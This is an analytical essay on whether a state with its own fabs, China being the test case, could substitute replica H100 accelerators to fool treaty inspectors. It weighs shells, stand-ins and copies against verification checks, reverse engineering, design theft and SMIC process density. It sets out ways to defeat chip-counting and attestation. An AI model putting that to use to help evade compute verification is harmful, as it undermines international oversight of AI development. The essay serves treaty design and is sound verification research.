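# Could a state with its own chip fabs build convincing replicas of declared AI accelerators?

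## What a replica must get past, and how an H100 is built

An AI accelerator is a processor package built for the matrix arithmetic that modern AI systems run on. Companies train their largest models on thousands of accelerators at once, and only a few firms can make them. Accelerators are also physical objects that inspectors can count. Many proposals for an international agreement on AI therefore begin with the hardware. States would declare how many accelerators they have and where they keep them, and inspectors would check the declarations on behalf of the other parties.

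A state could try to cheat by substitution. It would declare its accelerators honestly, then swap some of them for replicas and move the genuine ones to an undeclared site. A replica is any object that a state puts in the place of a declared accelerator so that inspectors take it for the genuine one. If the state replaced 1,000 of the 10,000 accelerators in a declared data centre, inspectors would still count 10,000, and the state would have 1,000 accelerators to use as it liked. Writers on the subject often call the inspected state the prover and the inspectors the verifier.

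Leaving the 1,000 chips off the declaration would be much less work, but other people may know about them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, expect states to find each other's chips through supply-chain tracking, intelligence work, power consumption and whistleblowers. A rival that already knows roughly how many chips a state bought would notice that the declaration was short, unless replicas made up the difference.

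NVIDIA's H100 is a sensible chip to test the idea on because the draft treaty measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one H100. China is the sensible state to consider because the draft treats it and the United States as the two powers that any agreement needs. China also has its own chip factories (fabs), so it would not have to import every part of a replica.

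### What the proposed agreements rely on

Scher and colleagues' draft sets the most concrete rules. Any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must submit a register of these chips, listing their location, type, quantity and "serial or other unique identifiers where available", and then update it at least every 90 days. To move chips, a party must give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors may watch the move.

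Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. This rule is meant to stop a state from reporting a chip as dead and then using it, which is much simpler than building a replica. Together with the draft's ban on salvaging components, it would also cut off one source of genuine parts for replicas.

The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take two years to reach that limit. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days, ignoring the losses from making many chips work together. A state would therefore not have to swap tens of thousands of chips for replicas to gain something.

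Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapts a simple checking method from nuclear inspections. Every chip has a unique identifier. Inspectors pick a random sample of identifiers from the register, the operator gives them access to those chips, and the inspectors confirm that each one is present and that nobody has tampered with it. Baker uses this to show that reliable accounts are possible, not as a policy suggestion. The method works well against plain removal, because the operator cannot produce a chip that is gone. Against replicas, it depends on how inspectors confirm a chip's identity, because reading a serial number off a label doesn't show that the chip is genuine.

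Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe much the same system of registry, counting and random samples, with security cameras to make sure chips stay where they are. They consider it technically feasible today, though politically hard. In 2024 they estimated that their alternative, a chip that proves its own location remotely, was at least two years away. They say inspectors should expect to face a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on an AI project and potentially billions more on evading verification. It seems right to assume the same opponent for replicas.

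*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, including inspections of data centres and semiconductor plants, and lists ways to evade several of them. It notes that a state could evade the analysis of customs data by making chips locally. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues propose monitoring production as well, from memory and processor dies through testing and packaging to final assembly. A state with its own fabs would then have to make its replicas before monitoring began, at a hidden plant, or at a known plant whose output it under-reported.

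A state could probably swap in replicas most easily during the first 120 days, while it is writing its own register and no outsider has yet seen the chips. After that, cameras and observed transfers make a swap harder. The state could also send replicas to the shredder in place of genuine chips. Those replicas would have to fool inspectors only once, and little would be left to examine afterwards.

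### How an H100 is built

An H100, though people call it a chip, is an assembly of several chips, made in different factories, on a circuit board. A replica may have to reproduce any of the H100's parts, depending on how closely the inspectors look.

The computing die at the centre of the H100 does its arithmetic. A die is a piece of processed silicon cut from a larger wafer. NVIDIA's technical launch post (2022) gives this one an area of 814 square millimetres and 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits. NVIDIA's architecture whitepaper gives the same transistor count. Both documents list the manufacturing process as 4N, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC customised for NVIDIA.

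4N is a process node, meaning a generation of chip manufacturing. Makers name nodes in nanometres or with their own labels, and the names no longer correspond to the size of any particular feature on the chip. A newer node generally fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy to switch them. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, and a factory on an older node cannot simply match that density.

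The die's size is another difficulty. The machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or about 858 square millimetres, and the H100's die fills 95 percent of this area, known as the reticle limit. A large die has more room for flaws, and one flaw in a bad place can make it useless, so large dies tend to have a lower yield (the share of manufactured dies that work). The full design, called GH100, has 144 streaming multiprocessors, which are identical blocks of arithmetic units. NVIDIA copes with flaws by using only 132 of these blocks in the main version of the H100, so a die with a defect in one or two blocks can still be sold as an H100.

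Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sit around the computing die. Each is a pile of memory dies placed millimetres from the processor so that data can travel between them quickly. The H100 has five working stacks of 16 GB each, for a total of 80 GB. According to NVIDIA's post, the full GH100 design has six stacks and the H100 has five, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, a trade-press article, describes a package with six stacks, two of them spare. NVIDIA's figure of five is preferable because it fits the ten memory controllers, two per stack, that NVIDIA lists for the same product. Someone building a replica would still have to find out what occupies the sixth position, because an X-ray would show it.

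The H100's memory connects to its processor through 5,120 data lines, from ten controllers of 512 bits each. An ordinary circuit board could not fit nearly that many in so small a space, so the lines run through an interposer, a finely wired layer beneath the computing die and its memory. The interposer uses a TSMC packaging technology called CoWoS, according to Wccftech. It rests on a substrate, a coarser base that leads the connections out of the package, and the package is fixed to a board. Wccftech reports more than 30 voltage regulators on that board. They supply a chip with a maximum power of 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's product page.

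All of this describes the SXM version, a module for servers that hold four or eight H100s. The 2022 post also lists a plug-in card with 114 working multiprocessors and an older kind of memory, HBM2e, and the product page lists a card called the H100 NVL, with 94 GB of memory and a power limit of 350 to 400 watts. A register entry that lists only "H100" therefore does not specify which version inspectors should find. The document they use also matters, because NVIDIA labelled its 2022 performance figures as preliminary and gave the memory bandwidth as 3 TB per second, whereas the product page now lists 3.35. A test based on the older figure would accept memory that is 10 percent too slow.

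The remaining parts are information. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages the accelerator, running on control processors inside it. With secure boot, the chip runs only firmware that carries its maker's cryptographic signature. Chip makers also commonly write identity data into fuses, which are elements in the silicon that the factory can set permanently.

An H100 is identified partly by a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. This allows attestation, in which the chip responds to a request with a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. Scher and Thiergart find it unclear how well the H100 protects its key, and they think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states. A state that extracted a key could use it to make another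 chip pass for the original H100.

### Shells, stand-ins and copies

Replicas differ in how much of this assembly they reproduce, and it helps to have names for three kinds.

A shell looks like the declared chip but cannot do its work. It might be a correct-looking module around an empty package, or around a cheap processor that responds to a few simple commands.

A stand-in does an H100's work with a different circuit design. The natural candidate is a domestic accelerator, such as one of Huawei's Ascend series, placed in an H100's housing and running software that makes it respond as an H100 would.

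A copy reproduces the original circuit transistor by transistor, or nearly so. To make one, a state would have to recover the H100's netlist (the list of the circuit's components and their connections) and then manufacture the design on a process dense enough for it.

The effort rises steeply from shell to copy. The reward moves the other way, which is easy to overlook. A shell frees a whole H100 at the price of a piece of theatre. A perfect copy also frees a whole H100, but a state that can make perfect copies could leave the H100s where they are and run the copies in secret. What it gains by swapping is only the difference between the two chips. So substitution pays best with replicas that are much worse than the original at computing, and the state needs them to be good in whatever respects the inspectors test. (A shell has a cost of its own, since the declared data centre loses the output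 of every chip the state has replaced. If the inspectors also check what the data centre produces, they may notice.)

### The checks

Inspectors can test an accelerator in at least six ways, listed here from least to most rigorous. The more rigorous tests also tend to be more expensive and intrusive.

1. Serial number and appearance. The inspector reads the number on the module, compares it with the register, and looks at the markings, dimensions and connectors. A scale might help, as an H100 is a dense object with a good deal of metal in it. This takes minutes per chip. Scher and colleagues note in their discussion of chip factories that a chip's function and capabilities are hard to tell from the outside, so not much should rest on this check alone.

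2. X-ray of the package. An X-ray image shows the outlines of the dies, the number of memory stacks and the pattern of solder connections without anyone opening anything. Ordinary X-ray equipment does not resolve single transistors. Arms inspectors have used the method on larger objects: under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could in some cases X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant.

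3. Attestation. The inspector sends the chip a request and checks the signed answer with the maker's public key. The answer covers the chip's identity and its firmware. It is evidence about the rest of the hardware only so long as the key has never left the chip it was made for.

4. A timed workload. The inspector has the chip run a program whose correct result is known, and measures how long it takes. A genuine H100 could in principle read through its entire 80 GB of memory in about 24 milliseconds, and it performs close to a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second when it gets no help from skipping zeros. Real programs run below these peaks, so the inspector needs a reference time from a chip that everyone accepts as genuine. The inspector also has to cut the tested chip off from other machines, or one of them could do the work in its place.

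5. Opening the package. A technician removes the lid and, if necessary, separates the dies from the interposer. Now the inspectors can measure the computing die, read the markings on it and look at the memory stacks themselves. The chip will not usually work again.

6. Imaging the die. A laboratory strips the die layer by layer, photographs each layer under a microscope and compares the circuit with a reference. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list a version of this among the open research problems, namely deciding whether a scanned layout matches the code in which engineers described the chip. Inspectors who have a genuine H100 to take apart could compare one set of images with another, which ought to be easier.

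| Check | Components it tests | Chip must be running | Chip survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number and appearance | Label, housing, visible parts of the board | No | Yes |
| X-ray | Size and position of dies, number of HBM stacks, solder connections | No | Yes |
| Attestation | Private key, identity data, firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Timed workload | Speed and numerical results of the computing die, HBM capacity and bandwidth | Yes | Yes |
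| Opening the package | Computing die's size and markings, HBM stacks, interposer | No | Usually not |
| Imaging the die | The circuit itself | No | No |

A replica that passes a rigorous check may still fail an easy one, because the checks test different parts. A weak processor with a stolen key could pass attestation but take far too long on a timed workload. A fast domestic accelerator might finish the workload in time, but an X-ray would show that its dies have the wrong outlines. Whether a replica is convincing therefore depends on which checks the inspectors are allowed to run.

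The states would have to negotiate which checks inspectors may use, and they are likely to disagree most about the last two in the table. The first four leave the chip intact, and inspectors could in principle apply them to every accelerator on a site. The last two destroy the chip even if it is genuine. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 a chip, so inspectors would open only a small random sample. That expense is modest for a treaty between great powers, but a state with nothing to hide might still object to outsiders dismantling its hardware, and a state with shells in its racks would have every reason to make the same objection.

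## Recovering the design from a genuine chip

A replica could pass a laboratory comparison with a genuine chip only if its die copied NVIDIA's design. The state could recover that design by reverse engineering genuine chips, or it could steal the design files. Reverse engineering destroys chips, but fifty H100s cost about $1.5 million at 2025 prices, which is trivial for a project like this. The state would do best to dismantle them before it compiles its register of chips, because it would have to account for any it destroyed later.

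### What a teardown gives

The term "reverse engineering" covers jobs of very different sizes. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that rely on reverse engineering, separates system-level teardowns, technology analysis and circuit extraction. In a teardown, engineers open the product and list its components. In technology analysis, they cut through the die and measure its layers, materials and smallest features to learn how the factory made it. Circuit extraction recovers the circuit's components and all the connections between them.

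Teardowns and measurements of advanced chips are routine, and firms such as TechInsights sell them. They would be enough for building a shell or a stand-in, since the state needs only the outlines, markings and positions of the parts. A copy requires extracting the full design, so having taken an advanced chip apart is weak evidence of being able to copy it.

Hepp and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists, themselves included, and could use 19 of the interviews for most questions. They asked how critical an attack would be if it required a given reverse-engineering result, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks that need only the opened package averaged 0.91, and those that need measurements of the process averaged 0.79. The average was 0.34 for attacks that need a complete but uninterpreted netlist, and 0.07 for those that need a complete understanding of what the circuit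 does. These are the opinions of a few experts, and the question wasn't about copying a processor. Still, the gap between 0.34 and 0.07 matters here because it is unclear how much of the circuit a copier has to understand.

### From package to netlist

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual sequence. Technicians remove the package to reach the die. They often cut through one die, destroying it, to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of. On another die, they remove the top layer, photograph what lies underneath, and repeat this down to the transistors. The surface has to stay flat throughout. If one corner wears away faster than another, a single photograph will show parts of two layers, and the lost material can't be restored.

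The features are too small to photograph with visible light, so operators use a scanning electron microscope. It covers only a small patch at a time, so they photograph each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles into one picture per layer, then stacks the pictures so that the vertical connections, called vias, meet the right wires above and below.

Next, the software has to identify the circuits in the images. Designers build most digital logic by reusing standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as an AND gate or a one-bit store. A program can compare each patch of the image with a library of known cells. If the copier has no library for that factory's process, it can build one by looking for recurring patterns. Tracing the wires and vias between the cells then gives the netlist.

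At this stage the netlist is an enormous list of gates without names or structure. Engineers group the gates into registers and arithmetic units, using clues such as shared control signals, and compare the groups with known circuits. If they suspect that a block is a multiplier, for example, formal verification software can prove or refute it. Engineers then reconstruct the control logic that decides which operation happens when, and a specialist works out what the whole design is for. Karadağ and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on the early steps and barely explored the late ones, which still depend on experts working by hand.

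### Why imaging is the easier part

A state could handle the amount of data from imaging a chip. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so one layer takes about 3.3 × 10^13 pixels if each is 5 nm wide. A single electron beam recording 100 million pixels a second would need roughly four days per layer, or about 75 days for 20 layers. At one byte a pixel, the images of all 20 layers would fill 0.65 petabytes, which a medium-sized data centre could easily store.

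This estimate is somewhat optimistic. It leaves out the overlap between tiles and the time spent moving the sample. The narrowest wires on a chip of this generation are also only around 15 nm wide, or about three pixels across. Halving the pixel size would quadruple the imaging time to about 300 days and the data to about 2.6 petabytes. Ten microscopes would cut the time to about a month.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, similarly aimed in its RAVEN programme to image and reconstruct every layer of one square centimetre of a 10 nm chip in less than 25 days. At that rate, one set of equipment would take about 200 days to do the same for an H100. The 25-day figure was a goal, so it isn't evidence of what IARPA's contractors achieved.

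*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) gives a more practical estimate of several months to acquire and process the layout of a whole processor, using better-controlled layer removal than its researchers needed. They removed layers from an ordinary PC processor to reach one memory array, so they could ignore damage elsewhere on the die.

### X-rays

X-ray imaging would remove the risk of ruining a layer, because it can look inside a chip without stripping it. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) reports the best published result at an advanced node. The team imaged part of a commercial 7 nm chip and could make out individual transistors. The chip was an AMD processor, according to Flaherty in *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*.

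In ptychography, researchers move the sample through an X-ray beam in small overlapping steps and record the pattern of scattered rays at each step. A computer then works out the image from these patterns, so no lens is needed. Aidukas and colleagues found that the beam wobbled slightly, so they took many short exposures at each point and grouped those in which the beam had been in the same place. *New X-ray world record*, an announcement from the Paul Scherrer Institute, the Swiss laboratory where they did the work, gives the previous record as 15 nm, from 2017.

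The team first had to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip. They recorded 14,000 resolution elements a second. If an element is a cube 4 nm on a side, scanning just the lowest micrometre of an H100's circuitry at that speed would take nearly 30,000 years.

Coarser methods are faster, though still far too slow. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) scanned a cube 20 micrometres on a side in just under three hours. At that rate, covering the area of an H100's die would take about 700 years. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute have also imaged a flat 16 nm chip at about 19 nm resolution without cutting out a sample. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used deep learning to speed up the reconstruction of such images.

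High-resolution X-ray imaging is still too slow for large-scale chip inspection, according to Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*. Brighter X-ray sources will help, and so will the methods that paper proposes, which exploit the layered structure of chips. All of these experiments used synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators. Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory is much cruder. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, reconstructed part of a 130 nm chip, and *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) gives the resolution of most commercial tools as 300 nm to 1 micrometre. For the next few years, a copier would therefore use X-rays to check small regions and electron microscopes for everything else.

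### Where the errors come from

A copier needs a nearly perfect netlist, and mistakes at each step carry over to the next. Karadağ and colleagues list dust on the sample, uneven removal of layers, charge buildup under the beam, and thin wires that merge in the image as sources of error. They conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip and that people will always have to correct the software's output. With 80 billion transistors, an error rate of one in a million would leave 80,000 mistakes. Some would be harmless, but a single one in the control logic could stop the chip from working.

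Aligning the images gets harder as the chip gets larger. If each image covers a 50-micrometre square, an H100 needs about 325,000 per layer, not counting overlap, whereas Hepp and colleagues describe scans of up to 1,000 images. Neighbouring layers must also line up to within about a wire's width everywhere on a die over 25 mm long, or the software will connect vias to the wrong wires.

In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues ran one of the few public tests on real chips. One team simulated tampering by making 40 small changes to the layout files of finished chips at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. A second team photographed the chips and looked for differences between the images and the altered files. It found 37 of the changes, missing three on the 28 nm chip, and raised about 500 false alarms in roughly 1.5 million cells.

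That is one false alarm per 3,000 cells. If an H100 has four billion logic cells, which is a guess based on its transistor count, the same rate would give about 1.3 million doubtful cells. At a minute each, checking them would take about 12 person-years, which a state could easily staff. The missed changes are more worrying, because nobody knows to look for them. The second team also had layout files that matched the chips in all but 40 places. A copier's task is much harder, because it has no layout to compare with and the chip is made at a node several generations newer.

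The H100's regularity would help, though. Its 144 streaming multiprocessors share one design, so a copier could compare the netlists recovered from all of them and take the majority version wherever they differ. This would remove random errors, such as those caused by specks of dust, but not systematic ones, such as software confusing two similar cells, which recur in every block.

### How far automation has come

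Most recent work on reading the images uses machine learning. Researchers usually train a model on images in which someone has labelled every wire and cell. Because labelling is slow, they have also generated artificial images from layout files, adapted general-purpose image models, and tried methods that need no labels. Karadağ and colleagues report promising results, but a model trained on one chip tends to do badly on another because materials, shapes and imaging conditions differ. They regard automated recognition across varied chips as unsolved.

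A state with its own chip industry has an advantage over a university here because it has both real chips and their layout files. China has an even greater advantage because Huawei designed the Kirin 9000, a phone processor that TSMC made in 2020 on its 5 nm process, which is closely related to NVIDIA's 4N. If Huawei kept the design files, it could photograph its own chip and train software on images whose correct layouts it already knows. It would also know what many of TSMC's standard cells look like.

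Little published work on extracting circuits from chips comes near this node. Karadağ and colleagues reviewed papers up to December 2025, including 40 with a stated node. Most of those 40 studied chips at between 180 and 28 nm, and only four dealt with FinFETs, the upright transistors that factories adopted at around 22 nm and that the H100 uses.

Public research probably understates what states can do. The review left out papers that weren't in English, which matters when the test case is China. It also found that authors with defence funding or affiliations released tools or data with 10 percent of their papers, compared with 19 percent for authors with neither defence nor industry ties. But Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers, so some published successes may be weaker evidence than they seem.

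### Turning a netlist into a chip

Even with a perfect netlist, a fab would still need a layout, which gives the exact shapes to print on every layer. The H100's layout follows the rules of TSMC's 4N process, and other fabs have different minimum widths and spacings and different standard cells. SMIC's transistors are also less densely packed, so the circuit would take up more room.

Engineers would have to replace each cell with its equivalent from the new fab's library, rebuild the on-chip memories, then place everything and route the wires again. They would also have to make sure signals arrive on time. The H100 runs at up to nearly 2 GHz, so a signal has about half a nanosecond to get from one register to the next. On a slower process, some signals will arrive late. Engineers can fix this by lowering the clock speed, which a timed workload would reveal, or by splitting the slow step into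 two, which changes the circuit.

This is why a copier needs to understand the design and can't just trace it. Engineers can't safely split a step in a block whose purpose they don't know, and when the first chips come back from the fab with faults, they need to know what each part should have been doing. A genuine H100 would help a lot, because they could run any program on it and compare the results with a simulation. But they wouldn't have NVIDIA's test suite, and a simulation of the entire chip runs millions of times slower than the chip does.

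Some of the design doesn't appear in the pictures. Hepp and colleagues discuss an attack that alters only the dopants, the impurities that set a transistor's electrical behaviour, and say that electron microscopy can't detect the change. A copier could therefore get all the wiring right and still choose the wrong type of transistor. The state would also have to design its own circuits to drive the memory and the links between chips, because these circuits handle signals whose exact voltages and timing matter, and their behaviour depends heavily on the manufacturing process.

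### People, money and time

Published design costs give a rough idea of the effort. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that designing a large chip costs about $300 million at 7 nm and $540 million at 5 nm. Some engineers think these figures are too high, and the figures include architecture and software work, most of which a copier could skip. If the remaining work costs half the 7 nm figure, or $150 million, and an engineer with the necessary tools costs $150,000 a year, the redesign would take 1,000 engineer-years, for example 400 people working for two and a half years.

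Recovering the netlist comes first and might take a hundred or more specialists one to two years, although part of the redesign could overlap with it. Each trial run through the fab adds several months, and two or three runs would be normal. Four to five years in total seems a reasonable guess, but it could take much less or much more time. China has enough chip engineers for this, but the same engineers design its domestic accelerators.

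For a treaty, the time reverse engineering takes matters more than its cost. A state that began after signing would be years too late for the first 120 days, when a swap is easiest. It would have to start long before an agreement looked likely, or plan for a riskier swap later.

Copying would also be a poor investment unless the state meant to replace many thousands of chips or couldn't buy more at any price. The $150 million it would spend before manufacturing anything would buy about 4,800 H100s at $31,000 each.

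### Stealing the files

A state that stole the right files could skip the imaging, the netlist extraction and most of the interpretation. The code that describes what the circuit does would be the most useful, because design software can translate it for a different fab. The finished layout would help less, since no Chinese fab runs 4N. Even with the code, the state would have to do the placement, the timing, the memory and link circuits, and the trial runs, so theft might shorten the project to around three years.

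In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network, and NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information. The group claimed to have a terabyte of data, including hardware design files, and published source code for some of NVIDIA's graphics software. NVIDIA announced the H100 a month later, so much of the chip's design must have been on the company's systems during the break-in, but there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained it.

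Hackers linked to China reportedly spent over two years, until early 2020, inside the network of the Dutch chip maker NXP, looking for chip designs. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files, some of them about the company's AI chips.

Thieves have also taken manufacturing knowledge. US prosecutors accused a former Micron employee of taking about 900 files on memory chips to the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC, which was developing memory technology with a Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, and a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2 nm process.

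There is no public proof in any of these cases that somebody stole a complete accelerator design and built the chip from it. But a successful theft by an intelligence service would probably stay secret, and inspectors could do little to detect it. Treaty designers should probably assume that a determined state could have the H100's design files, and rely on the difficulty of manufacturing to stop it from building replicas.

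### What the Soviet Union managed

The Soviet Union copied Western chips and computers for about two decades, often with the support of its intelligence services. Intel introduced the 8080 processor in 1974, and the Soviet version, later sold as the KR580VM80A, was in use in a computer by 1979. The 8080 had around 5,000 transistors, with features several micrometres across. A small team could trace such a circuit from photographs, and Soviet factories could print something very close to the original layout, but the H100 has about 16 million times as many transistors.

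Larger systems took longer. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, sold its first VAX in 1977, and a Soviet machine that could run VAX software, the SM-1700, went into production around 1987. The Soviet Union also tried to obtain original VAXes, and in 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a large one on its way there. DEC's engineers expected the Soviets to examine their chips under a microscope, and on a VAX processor of the late 1980s they etched a joke in clumsy Russian about stealing the very best.

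A lag like this was a serious weakness for a country that wanted competitive computers. It would matter much less to a state that wanted replicas, because a replica only has to match the chip in the register, and the H100 dates from 2022. If the state started now and needed five years, its copies could still stand in for H100s, provided the declared data centre was still running them.

A replica accelerator would have to match the original more closely than the Soviet copy of Intel's 8080 did. The Soviet chip ran the same programs as Intel's, which was enough for its users. But hobbyists later found that it handles one unusual kind of interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current task to deal with another, differently from the original. Ordinary software almost never triggers the difference, but an inspector who knew about it could tell the two chips apart with a short test.

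## Making the die on a domestic process

A state that has the H100's design still needs a fab that can print it. TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for the finest layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and its densest process in mass production is N+3. An H100 redrawn for N+3 would be about a fifth larger than the original and too large to print in one exposure.

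### Printing fine lines with older machines

A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer from a plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The longer the wavelength of the light, the further apart the lines have to be. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and DUV light one of 193 nm. Pitch is the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next. The best DUV machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, but the smallest pitch they can print in a single exposure is still around 80 nm. The finest wires on N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

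SMIC closes this gap with multi-patterning, which builds up one layer in several rounds. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every other line, then prints the lines in between from a second mask. The two exposures must line up to within a few nanometres, or half the wires will sit too close to their neighbours and some will miss the vias that should connect them to the next layer.

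For its tightest layers, SMIC uses a method that avoids some of this risk. The fab prints lines at a coarse pitch, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, so the wafer has twice as many lines at half the pitch. Repeating the process gives four times as many. The fab doesn't need a second exposure to position the new lines, but they are long and unbroken, so it needs more masks to cut them into useful lengths and must align those cuts carefully.

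In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute count more than 80 lithography steps for a modern 7 nm chip. A DUV machine has to expose each of the dozen or so critical layers two to four times. They estimate that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. Each additional round also requires more coating, etching and cleaning, which creates more chances for dust to cause a defect. Alignment errors become more serious as the rounds add up, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*.

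SMIC has the machines it needs to make the die. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out that ASML's NXT:1980 scanners, which export rules let into China, are good enough for 7 nm-class logic. They think the same scanners could probably make more advanced chips, at low throughput and yield. A state that wants a few thousand replicas and doesn't have to sell them can tolerate much more waste than a company selling phones.

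### What teardowns found in N+2 and N+3

SMIC publishes very little about these processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who bought Huawei phones and cut up the processors. N+2, SMIC's second 7 nm-class process, appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S. N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

TechInsights measured the structures of the Kirin 9030 and confirmed that it was made on SMIC's N+3 process (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Industry observers had previously guessed that the chip used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights concluded that N+3 is a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology and is still well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. The detailed figures are available only to subscribers.

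SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, STEEL, compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone processor that TSMC made on N6, an improved 7 nm process that does use EUV. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives N+3 a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6. It also describes a possible successor, N+4, whose density of 137.8 million would match that of TSMC's 5 nm process, N5. N5 is the nearest public comparison for the H100, which is made on 4N, a process TSMC developed from the N5 family.

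| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm | about 51 nm |
| Tightest metal pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | about 28 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm | about 210 nm |
| Peak density (million transistors per square mm) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 | 137.8 |

The values in the N+2 column are calculated backwards from the percentage changes that the STEEL Team and colleagues report. The density calculation assumes that N+2's cells differ from N+3's only in size. The three lengths for N5 are the commonly published ones.

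These are peak densities. They come from a standard formula that averages the densities of two small circuits, a simple logic gate and a one-bit store, each packed as tightly as the process allows. Real chips never reach them because they also need room for long wires, power delivery and slower or larger components.

SMIC beat N6 partly by printing finer wires and partly by shrinking the cells. N+3 uses only two fins per transistor, where earlier processes had three or four, and it puts the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate instead of off to one side. The wires in the lowest metal layer are too closely spaced for double patterning, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning. Every N6 layer that STEEL measured had wide enough spacing for double patterning.

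The two teardown firms disagree about how much N+3 improved on N+2. According to Wccftech, TechInsights believes the spacing of fins and gates hardly improved, whereas STEEL measured a gate pitch 9.5 percent smaller. STEEL measured a handful of cuts through one chip, so the question isn't settled. If TechInsights is right, N+3 would have closer to 103 million transistors per square millimetre, which would make the problem in the next part worse.

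### Fitting 80 billion transistors

The H100 averages 98 million transistors per square millimetre, which is 71 percent of N5's peak density. If a copy also reached 71 percent of peak density on N+3, it would average about 81 million, and its die would have to be about 990 square millimetres. On N+2, the die would have to be about 1,200 square millimetres. Both exceed the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres.

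This estimate is rough because it treats the whole chip as one kind of circuit. An H100 contains a lot of on-chip memory, and memory cells often shrink less than logic between processes, but that makes little difference here. STEEL estimates N+3's densest memory cell at 0.026 square micrometres, and TSMC has published 0.021 for N5, so memory would grow by about 24 percent and logic by 21 or 22.

Analogue circuits matter more, because those that drive the HBM and the links to other chips barely shrink from one process to the next. They would take up about the same area on N+3 as on 4N. If they occupy a fifth of the H100, the estimate for the copy's die falls to about 950 square millimetres. For the copy to fit within the reticle limit, three quarters of the H100 would have to be circuits of this kind, which isn't plausible for a chip full of arithmetic units. The standard cells could push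 the estimate up. STEEL found only one set in the Kirin 9030, a dense set with weak transistors, so wherever NVIDIA used larger and stronger cells for speed, a copier might need to wire several weak ones side by side. A die of 900 to 1,100 square millimetres seems a fair estimate, and that whole range exceeds the reticle limit.

A copier could save space on the die by leaving out parts that the H100 doesn't use. Twelve of the design's 144 streaming multiprocessors are spares. If the multiprocessors fill half the die, omitting the spares would save only about 40 square millimetres. Omitting the circuits for the sixth memory stack, which is also unused, would save a little more.

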